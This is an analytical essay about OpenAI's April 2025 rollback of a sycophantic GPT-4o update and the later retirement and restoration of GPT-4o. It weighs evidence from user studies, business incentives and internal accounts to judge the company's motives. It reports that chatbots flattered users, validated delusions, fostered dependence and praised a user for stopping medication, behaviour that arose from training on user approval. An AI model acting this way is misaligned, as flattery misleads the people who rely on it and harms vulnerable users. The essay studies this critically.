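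The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who has fallen out with a sister has a self-image to defend, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people asked for AI help more often on complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when identity or ego is involved. People may therefore prefer more agreement when discussing a family dispute than a tax bill, but neither experiment covered the full range of agreement for both subjects.

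If users prefer a middle level of flattery, what a developer loses by correcting a model depends on where the model started. A developer that has overshot that level can reduce the flattery and lose nothing, and may even gain users, but one that goes below it will lose some. Only the second kind of correction is a sacrifice and therefore strong evidence of stewardship. The April rollback looks more like the first kind, because OpenAI went back to a March version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026. The favorable A/B test is evidence against that reading.

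### Whether the appeal lasts

A company that sells subscriptions needs people to be satisfied next month as well as today. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed about 2,000 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They studied relationship-seeking, which is how warmly a model behaves and how much it acts like a friend. This overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same. By directly altering the model's internal activity, they could set its warmth anywhere from −1 (cold and formal) to +1.

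People liked moderately warm models best and reacted against the warmest. In the first session they rated the warm models 11 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as they grew used to the warm models and began to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm models more helpful. When the researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on the same scale, or mildly warm. Developers seem to have ended up near the middle, whether or not they meant to.

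On this evidence, short trials exaggerate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later, which supports OpenAI's first explanation of the April failure, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people who had talked to the warm models were sadder when their conversations ended, and that this sadness grew over the month even as the pleasure faded. The researchers describe this as a divergence between wanting and liking. A company that judges its product by how many people return each day would count that wanting as success.

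Ibrahim and colleagues found that the appeal of sycophancy faded less in a three-week study of 1,364 people discussing personal problems. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral group. The studies used different manipulations and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that users will always turn against flattery if a company waits.

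Some users do leave. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, people who had tried to stop the flattery by giving the model instructions felt that this made it less intelligent, and some stopped using AI for emotional matters. A company that counts only its remaining users' ratings would miss the views of those who left.

### GPT-4o and the growth of ChatGPT

Experiments can show what people prefer in a trial, but not what OpenAI's managers believed about their own product. The best public evidence of those beliefs is *Wall Street Journal* reporting based largely on unnamed insiders. People involved in training GPT-4o told the newspaper that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. Those choices are a different signal of approval from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings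 that OpenAI added to training in April 2025. If some of that training happened before April, OpenAI was already using user approval to train the model when it added the ratings.

The same insiders said that people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. This doesn't show that flattery caused the growth, because a more capable model would have attracted people without it. *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, from the newsletter Sources, points out that GPT-4o was also the first OpenAI model to handle several media, such as text and images, within a single system. Separately, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that a shift toward training on users' feedback had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic and had significantly raised engagement on the internal dashboards that track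 daily users.

Of the public evidence, this comes closest to showing that OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep a flattering model, but it does not show that the company wanted flattery. Training on what users choose improves clarity, tone and usefulness, among other things, and the dashboards could not have separated the effects of these from the effect of praise. The managers had a method that brought people back and also produced sycophancy. In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", apparently believing that the company could now have the growth without the worst side effects. Someone who thought flattery itself was the valuable part would have had no reason to hope for that.

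### Who pays, and for what

The incentive to flatter also depends on how a developer earns its money. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, and OpenAI's money came mainly from subscriptions, sales to businesses and investors. Some Reddit users compared the April model to a social network that prolongs visits to sell more advertisements, but that comparison didn't yet fit OpenAI's business.

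A subscriber to a flat-rate plan pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, but each message adds to the company's computing costs, so long, adoring conversations are an expense. Flattery helps a subscription business only if it persuades people to sign up or stops them from canceling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions the rate at which subscribers leave OpenAI as a continuing challenge. By the third quarter of 2026, ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest bring in no subscription money, but each is a possible subscriber, and a growing audience helps a company that is raising money from investors.

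Advertising gives a developer a reason to want longer conversations, because they offer more places to show ads. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 on its free tier and its cheaper Go plan. About 200 days later, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI told the public that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise covers recommending a sponsor's products, but it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that has learned to be pleasant enough to keep people talking.

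Economists have begun to model these choices. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a service like ChatGPT should put an advertisement in an answer only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one, which includes the chance that a contented user will subscribe. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) adds that a company has to set its quality, advertising and prices together, since a better answer makes an advertisement more valuable but the interruption more annoying. Both papers are about advertisements, but Zhang and colleagues' rule applies fairly well to flattery. A flattering answer wins approval now and may reduce trust later, so a developer that expects to keep its users for years has more reason to limit flattery than one that needs good figures this quarter.

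Business customers should want flattery least, because the company paying for the software is often not the one enjoying the praise, and it loses money if a model praises a faulty design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument about safety in general. He told *Fortune* that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic relies heavily on such customers. More than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

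OpenAI's revenue has also been shifting toward businesses. Its finance chief said about 60% came from consumers and 40% from businesses in early 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. By November its president, Greg Brockman, was saying that businesses supplied most of it, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The same article puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion, so advertising is still only about 2% of the total.

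Anthropic's models are sycophantic, which they wouldn't be if the source of revenue alone decided the matter. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models from Anthropic and other developers, and every one took the user's side more than it opposed it. This may be partly because all the large developers train on human judgments of some kind, and people paid to judge answers also like agreement. The training method can produce sycophancy even when no one has a financial reason to want it, and a developer with good financial reasons to remove it may still fail.

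### Restraint as a selling point

A reputation for not flattering people can also be worth money. In February 2026 Anthropic bought its first Super Bowl advertisements, some of the most expensive airtime on American television. Mint says their central theme was OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, while Sources says they mocked the sycophancy GPT-4o was famous for. That week Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the tenth most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, apparently its highest position until then. Anthropic also announced a $30 billion investment the same week, so the ranking can't be credited to the advertisements alone.

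Anthropic may well believe what it advertised, but once restraint attracts customers, a developer can no longer cite its own restraint as proof that it cares about users. OpenAI's long public account of what went wrong in April doesn't prove concern either, because it won the company some goodwill among software developers.

This kind of reputation can protect users only so far, because they are poor judges of whether a chatbot deserves it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own views. If people can't tell flattery from candor, a developer can gain a reputation for candor without offering much of it, and can lose customers by being candid. Sources describes a Texas teacher who was so attached to GPT-4o, the most sycophantic model on the market, that she cried when OpenAI announced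 its retirement. She canceled her $20 subscription, took a $130 plan with Anthropic, which had mocked sycophancy, and moved her companion's memories to Claude.

Withdrawing a product can damage a company's standing with investors even when the public approves. In 2009 Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu published a study of consumer-product recalls in the United States between 1996 and 2007. They measured how each company's share price moved around the announcement, relative to the wider market. Companies that had acted early lost more value than those that had been passive, regardless of the type of company or product. The researchers attribute this to investors taking a prompt recall as a sign of serious trouble, on the reasoning that managers would not have moved so fast unless the losses ahead were large.

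If investors in AI companies reason in the same way, a developer concerned only with its value has a motive to wait until complaints are public, when investors would learn nothing new from a withdrawal. OpenAI's delay over the April weekend fits that motive, but also others. The comparison is loose because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and restoring last month's model is far cheaper than collecting a hundred thousand faulty strollers. A software company can also withdraw something so quietly that investors never notice, as OpenAI did with o4-mini that June. But the study counts against the common assumption that acting early is always the best way to protect a brand. A developer that publicly withdraws a popular model before anyone has complained may lose value by doing so, which would be evidence of concern for users rather than brand protection.

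### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows that a company interested only in money could reverse course as quickly as OpenAI did, so the quick reversal doesn't prove a change of heart. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI.

Suppose extra flattery would earn a company $5 million a month for 12 months, or $60 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a scandal soon after launch, which would cost $300 million over the year if the company left the model running. The expected cost of the scandal is 10% of $300 million, or $30 million. Subtracting that from the $60 million leaves an expected gain of $30 million, so the company launches.

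When the scandal comes, the 10% chance becomes a certainty and the company has to choose again. If it keeps the model, it will earn $60 million and lose $300 million. If it withdraws the model at once, it gives up the $60 million but might limit the damage to, say, $50 million.

| | Keep the model | Withdraw it at once |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (90% likely at launch) | Gain of $60 million | No gain or loss |
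| Scandal (10% likely at launch) | Loss of $240 million | Loss of $50 million |

Withdrawing the behavior is now better by $190 million. Between Thursday and Monday, the managers learned one new fact, but their values did not change.

The result depends on how much of the damage a withdrawal can still prevent. If the whole $300 million were lost as soon as the story broke, withdrawing the model would save nothing, and a company that cared only about money would keep it and collect the $60 million. Such a company would withdraw the model only if that saved more than $60 million. Skeptics who explain the April rollback as brand protection are therefore assuming that the public forgives a company that backs down quickly.

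Easy withdrawal also makes a reckless launch more attractive. A company that planned to keep the new model in place through any scandal should launch only if the chance of one is below 20%. If it could instead restore the old model within a day, at a cost of $50 million, it should launch whenever the chance is below about 55%. At another company or on another occasion, the kind of quick rollback that OpenAI's admirers praise could be part of the reason the launch looked safe.

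A company that cared about its users could take the same steps if its managers believed at first that the flattery was harmless. It would act differently only in the top row of the table, where it would give up $60 million if its own staff found the harm before anyone else.

The scandal also changes later decisions. Once reporters and researchers are looking for sycophancy, the chance that they will catch the next flattering model might rise from 10% to 60%. At 60%, launching such a model loses money on average, even if the company withdraws it quickly. The company would start testing its models for sycophancy and holding back the ones that failed, even if it cared no more about its users than before.

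## Reconstructing what the developer knew and when

The speed of the April rollback is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because a company that cared only about money could have reversed course just as quickly. Stronger evidence could include what testers had told managers before the launch, or what managers told each other on the Sunday when they gave up on the update.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

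Evidence bears on a motive only if the competing explanations predict it differently. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio of 10 makes them ten times higher.

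The numbers in this example are invented. Someone first thinks that care for users and brand protection are equally likely motives. They guess that a developer acting out of care would withdraw a notorious model within four days 90% of the time, and that one protecting its brand would do so 85% of the time. The ratio of these is about 1.06, so learning that the withdrawal was that fast should raise their probability of care from 50% to about 51%. A developer that was just fixing a bad product would probably have moved about as fast.

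Suppose we find a message, sent before anyone outside the company had complained, in which a manager orders the withdrawal because the model is endangering people. If such a message would exist in 20% of cases where the motive was concern for users and 2% of cases where it was brand protection, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability that the motive was concern for users rises from 50% to 91%.

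Nobody knows the true percentages, but the exercise is still useful because it makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong. If an admirer and a skeptic each ask only whether the company they imagine, caring or cynical, would have pulled the model, both will say yes.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* and *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, report that OpenAI's management put engagement ahead of an internal warning. Both take this from a single *New York Times* investigation, so all three articles rely on one set of interviews for the claim. The Decoder also describes OpenAI's actions more firmly than the *Times* does. The *Times* reporters wrote that OpenAI had turned a dial that increased usage and had inadvertently destabilized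 some users, while The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction.

### Borrowing from a zoning case

American courts often have to work out the purpose of an institution whose members acted for different reasons. The best-known guidance is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land, and the developer sued, alleging racial discrimination.

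The justices observed that a body with a broad mandate rarely acts on a single concern, or even on one that could be called the main one. In a footnote, they cited an earlier warning that removing even a minor purpose can break up the majority behind a law. Likewise, if a rollback needed the support of both a safety researcher and a press officer, neither person's reason alone was the real one.

Two weeks before the launch, concern for users and brand protection were both official OpenAI policy. In its Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed among its goals preventing serious harm to users and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", and acknowledged that its goals could conflict.

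To find out whether an improper purpose played a part, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to start with the effect of a decision and then look at several kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- the historical background;
- the sequence of events that led up to the decision;
- departures from normal procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such cases;
- statements that the decision-makers made at the time, including minutes and reports.

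The housing developer lost because the village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, the request had gone through the usual steps, and the officials' recorded remarks were almost all about zoning. The justices wrote that the case would have been very different if the village had suddenly tightened its zoning on hearing about the housing plan.

The property developer had stressed that nobody asked the village's planner for an opinion. The justices found the omission curious, but the developer had not shown what part the planner normally played, so they could not tell whether leaving him out was unusual. The OpenAI case has the same gap in evidence.

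The comparison is limited because the judges were looking for a forbidden purpose, whereas protecting a brand is legal. The judges could also make witnesses testify. The plaintiff had the burden of proof, so its defeat showed only that it had failed to prove its case. Likewise, a lack of proof that OpenAI was protecting its brand would not show that it acted out of concern for users.

### The background to the April update

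*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives the fullest outside account of the launch. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when people were falling in love with companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst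 mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use it more, but the finding gave OpenAI reason to doubt that a rising return rate meant users were better off.

Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. This was controversial among colleagues, who wondered why it mattered whether people used it.

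A more specific warning came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this brought the behavior to the company's attention. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. So the leaders knew a month before the launch that something odd was happening to some users, but they did not know how many.

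Georgetown Law describes cuts to OpenAI's safety work before the launch. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on the safety of very advanced AI. In April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, the company substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing, and on 15 April it dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment. These changes suggest a company in a hurry, which can miss a fault like sycophancy whether or not its managers care about users. They therefore help explain the launch but are weak evidence of the motive for the withdrawal.

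### How HH reached everyone

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI picked the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

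HH also went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which people who know how the model should behave talk to it and judge how it feels. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, and Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

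An outsider would need to know how much influence the people who check a model's behavior usually had to judge whether releasing a model over their objections was a departure from normal procedure. The housing developer could not show this about the village planner. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's debut. If managers had held back some earlier candidates because Model Behavior objected, overruling the team in April would be a striking exception, and the return rate would be the obvious explanation. But if managers often overruled the team, the April decision was normal and the procedure itself was poor.

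OpenAI's description of its process makes the second possibility more likely. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Testers' doubts about a model's personality could not formally block a launch, and neither could evaluations of deception and hallucination, which the company used more to track progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was stunned that a bad vibe check had not been enough to stop a release, and wanted to give the testers a veto. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Both criticisms are about how OpenAI weighed evidence, and both could be right even if no one at the company wanted the model to flatter users.

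Two years after the Arlington Heights case, in a dispute over a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between acting "because of" an effect and acting "in spite of" it. That distinction fits the launch. Managers chose HH because users liked it and came back, and in spite of a team's complaint that it was too gushing. Nobody in the published interviews describes a manager who chose it because it flattered people. But the gushing was probably part of why users came back. A manager who pursues the return rate without asking what is raising it fails to take care, even if no one intended the flattery.

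### Two accounts of the objection

OpenAI's second post agrees with the employees on the outline of events but differs on several points.

| | OpenAI's post of 2 May | Employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| The A/B test | The few users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return daily |
| The hands-on testing | No explicit flag for sycophancy; some testers felt the model was slightly off | Model Behavior found HH over-validating and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
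| The reason for launching | Positive signals from users who tried it | Performance metrics outweighed the vibe check |
| The version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, a March version that was also sycophantic |

OpenAI's post listed usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but did not say that return visits had favored HH. The omission could be innocent in a brief technical summary. But a company that knew its critics suspected it of chasing engagement would have a stronger reason to leave the result out, so the omission is slight evidence that OpenAI was guarding its reputation when it wrote the post. It is not evidence of why OpenAI had withdrawn the model four days earlier.

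The disagreement about testing matters more. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the channel that a team had set up on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the problem. Someone had probably named the problem before the team set up the channel.

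Both accounts could still be true. "Hands-on testing" may mean a formal exercise with written results, and a tester can complain on Slack without putting the complaint in those results. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so the channel may have been about the model in general, with HH as the latest example. Or the testers may have disliked HH's tone at first and only later called it "sycophancy", since Model Behavior's complaint about over-the-top language was about tone and style.

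Either side could also be wrong. The employees spoke months later, after families had sued OpenAI over users' deaths, when they had a reason to want to be seen as having objected. Three people's memories of the same channel are stronger evidence than one person's, but less strong if they had discussed it with each other. OpenAI wrote its account while memories were fresh, but it had an interest in making the warning sound vague.

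The channel's messages would resolve most of this. If the first is dated after 25 April, OpenAI's version is accurate and the employees have the order of events wrong. If the channel was older and dealt with GPT-4o in general, both accounts are right. If Model Behavior opened it to discuss HH, and the managers who approved the launch read it, OpenAI's sentence was misleading and defensible only on a very narrow reading of "hands-on testing". Georgetown Law asks for this kind of record, including internal messages about sycophancy and the name of whoever authorized the release. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and retention, so they may obtain it.

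The dates would help establish motive by showing what managers knew when they approved HH. A manager who had heard only that HH felt slightly off could have approved it and then been sincerely horrified by the complaints on Saturday. But if the manager had read that HH would tell people whatever they wanted to hear, and approved it because it brought users back, they had already put growth ahead of that concern. We would then need more evidence to believe that they withdrew it three days later for the users' sake.

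### What people said that week

Minutes and statements from the time are often the best evidence of an institution's purpose. Several statements describe the launch and its causes, but they don't quite match. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had gone out with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the company had not been nuanced enough in how it used their feedback.

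OpenAI's two explanations also differ. In the first, on 29 April, OpenAI described training its models on users' thumbs ratings as though this were routine, but in the second it described the reward signal based on those ratings as new. The first explanation left out the testers' doubts and the fact that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

Explanations can change because a company is being evasive, or because people are describing a fault while they are still looking for it, and OpenAI's teams began analyzing HH only on Monday 28 April. The account became more embarrassing as it became more detailed, which favors the innocent reading, since a company making up excuses would be more likely to add details that made it look better.

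All these statements concern how the model came to flatter people. The public record contains almost nothing about the decision to withdraw it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI decided by Sunday to drop HH, but they don't report who decided, who argued for what, or whether anyone mentioned the user who had stopped taking medication. The next day, the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find the cause. Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". A manager might think that out of fear for users, fear of the press or professional embarrassment.

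### The return to GG

The version OpenAI restored is better evidence than anything its managers are known to have said. Altman's complaint about recent updates applied to both GG and HH, but the company kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Managers who mainly feared that flattery would hurt vulnerable people would have had a reason to go back further than GG, or at least to treat it as a stopgap and warn users about it. GG was enough for managers who wanted the complaints to stop, because it had not caused an uproar. It also suited managers who wanted the best product that users had been content with. The choice of GG is therefore more likely if the motive was brand protection or ordinary repair than if it was concern for users.

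But the difference is not large. Correct mathematics and working code are good for users too, and a caring manager could have judged that they outweighed a milder form of flattery. Restoring the previous week's version is also the safest response in an emergency. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the people in the war room may not have known how much better an older version would be. The evidence for care would be weaker still if OpenAI knew how sycophantic GG was and had no plan to replace it.

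The U.S. Supreme Court suggested a test for decisions with mixed motives. Once a plaintiff has shown that an improper purpose played a part, the institution can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. The test also works outside court, where we can ask whether a developer would have withdrawn the behavior without concern for its brand, and whether it would have done so without concern for users.

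OpenAI would probably have withdrawn HH even if it had not been concerned about vulnerable users. Its most vocal users hated the model, its chief executive had publicly called it annoying, and the previous version was ready to use.

It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have withdrawn HH if it had not feared for its reputation. Before the public outcry, the company had the March emails and the testers' objection, and it released HH anyway. This suggests that private warnings were not enough. But those warnings were much vaguer than what managers saw over the weekend, when users posted replies that praised a person for stopping medication. Had those conversations reached OpenAI privately, its managers might have acted on them. No known event before 27 April tests this, because nobody has shown that the company had such alarming evidence before the public did.

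### Three points in OpenAI's favor

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it had a rule against sycophancy before the scandal. Its April Model Spec gives the example of a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. An answer assuring him that she will if he is truly sorry violates the rule, as does one that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it lacks the traditional number of syllables. OpenAI had thus prohibited in writing the kind of reply that earns a thumbs-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported that OpenAI had already responded publicly in February to complaints that its models were too agreeable.

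However, publishing a rule takes little commitment until following it would mean stopping a launch. OpenAI admitted in the same document that the models it was selling did not yet fully follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on auditing whether models follow their developers' rules, uses the April update as an example of the gap. The stated reason for the rule is also that sycophancy "erodes trust", which matters to a business as much as to a friend. So the rule is good evidence that OpenAI did not set out to build a sycophantic model, but it does little to explain why the company withdrew one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, seems to have believed that OpenAI meant what it had written. The day before OpenAI completed the rollback, he told Goldman that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model with such different goals from the ones it wanted, which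 amounts to accusing it of losing control.

Defenders also credit OpenAI for publishing its mistake. The company admitted that it had overruled its testers, had no launch test for sycophancy, and had known about the risk. The last admission is the most significant, because a lawyer trying only to protect the company would have cut it. Adler said he respected the plain statement about testing. Ryan Lowe, another former employee, had been criticizing OpenAI over the episode but was glad it had shared more. Mowshowitz was scathing about the process but thanked the company for the disclosure.

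Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI's first explanation as very thin, and OpenAI published a fuller one only after people had complained. Much of the fuller account might have come out anyway, because dozens of employees knew what had happened and some would later talk to reporters. The AI researcher John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that even the fuller post had too little detail to show whether the company had made a simple deployment mistake or had a much deeper problem. Mowshowitz thought it was detailed enough to judge the launch decision, but not to explain how the model had become sycophantic.

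A company is more likely to be candid about a mistake if it takes the mistake seriously, so the post deserves some weight. But it is evidence about OpenAI's attitude on 2 May, which may not have been its attitude when it decided to withdraw the model. People who withdrew a model in a panic over headlines could still write an honest account of it a few days later.

Although the lack of a launch test reflects poorly on the company, it counts against one version of the skeptical reading, in which managers deliberately adjusted the amount of flattery to keep people coming back. Managers doing that would have wanted to measure it. Adler argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI did not know its model was disobeying its goals because the company lacked the right tests.

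Not knowing is a poor excuse when a developer could easily have found out. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone could download, one of them Anthropic's. OpenAI may also have had a test of its own. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it was publicly releasing difficult prompts it had begun collecting to test how well its models followed each principle in the Spec, including the principle that they should not be sycophantic.

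This does not contradict the post-mortem, in which OpenAI wrote that it had no "specific deployment evaluations" for sycophancy, but it does change what the missing test suggests. The company could have had suitable prompts and not used them to decide on launches, just as its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of that process. If a company has banned a fault and begun writing questions to detect it, leaving it out of launch decisions is a choice about priorities, even if an unconscious one, rather than a failure to think of measuring it. OpenAI has since published a larger set of evaluation prompts, which it describes as covering every part of the Spec that concerns text.

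An outsider cannot yet tell whether that choice was an oversight or a preference for not knowing, because either would have produced the same gap in the launch process. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which it was by disclosing whether anyone ran the February prompts on HH before 24 April and who saw the scores.

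## Following decisions that cost the developer users

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o after April 2025 are public, but few people outside the company have read its internal messages from that month. The company removed the model, restored it within days, restricted it and finally retired it, and it lost or risked losing paying users in the process.

A correction that loses customers is better evidence of concern for users than a cheap one, because fewer companies would make it. Cost alone doesn't identify the motive, though, since a company may give up some revenue to avoid a larger loss in court. Suppose managers expect a correction to lose the company C dollars of business and to save it L dollars in lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. They also expect it to spare users an amount of harm H, and they would pay v dollars to prevent each unit of that harm. They will make the correction when

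L + vH > C

A company that cares nothing for its users will correct a chatbot's behavior only when the correction saves more money than it costs. If a correction costs $40 million and saves $10 million, managers who go ahead must value protecting users at more than $30 million. If it saves $60 million, they would go ahead even if they placed no value on protecting users, so we can't infer from the $40 million cost how much they care.

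The inequality also applies to a company that undoes a correction. Its managers must have thought the protection was worth less than the business they would win back, or that the correction was itself hurting people. The inequality compares what managers expected at the time, so an unexpected loss doesn't show how much they were willing to lose.

### August 2025: GPT-4o goes and comes back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and retired GPT-4o and seven other models. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to avoid people-pleasing, and in OpenAI's own tests it flattered users far less than GPT-4o did. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers got no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5.

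Altman relented the next day and told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for everyone on a paid plan, which cost at least $20 a month according to VentureBeat. Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI lost some subscribers in those few days. The headline of Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) mentions cancellations, but OpenAI has not published how many there were. The wider audience seems to have been content, since Barchart reported Altman as saying that ChatGPT was reaching new daily highs. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reproduced a post in which he also admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. This suggests that managers did not foresee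 the protest and so did not knowingly accept the loss of subscribers.

The removal of GPT-4o also doesn't look much like a safety measure, because OpenAI removed o3 too, a model that people chose for logic and research. According to Willison, OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu with software that picks a model for each question. OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering as a deliberate correction, but it may have removed GPT-4o mostly to simplify the menu.

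The restoration is stronger evidence, because by then the managers knew what they were choosing. In its post of early August, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If this had been its main concern, we would expect the company to bring the model back with conditions tied to harm, such as a warning or a fixed end date. Instead, Altman announced that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to support it. A company repairing an unpopular product change would do the same, as would one protecting its sales at a time when the loudest complaint was about losing the model. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died in April after long conversations with ChatGPT, did not sue until later in August.

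In a thread on the forum LessWrong under the name Newgas, one contributor compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that realized its product was hurting people, cut them off, and then gave in when the addicts went wild. The comparison assumes that most people who wanted GPT-4o were addicted to it, but many were not. Some had built their work around it, and OpenAI took it from them overnight.

### Respect for adults' choice

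Altman gave a different reason for deferring to users. In a post that August, which Kellogg (2025) copied into *Bluesky Thread*, he wrote that most people can tell fiction from reality but a small percentage cannot, and that OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults". On this reading, the restoration rested on the principle that a competent adult who likes a warm model, and knows that it flatters, is entitled to use it, much as adults may drink or watch violent films.

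This argument is serious and fits part of what happened. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake because people had depended on the old models in their work. Restoring GPT-4o could also protect users, since someone who relies on a chatbot every night may be worse off losing it without warning than keeping it a few months longer.

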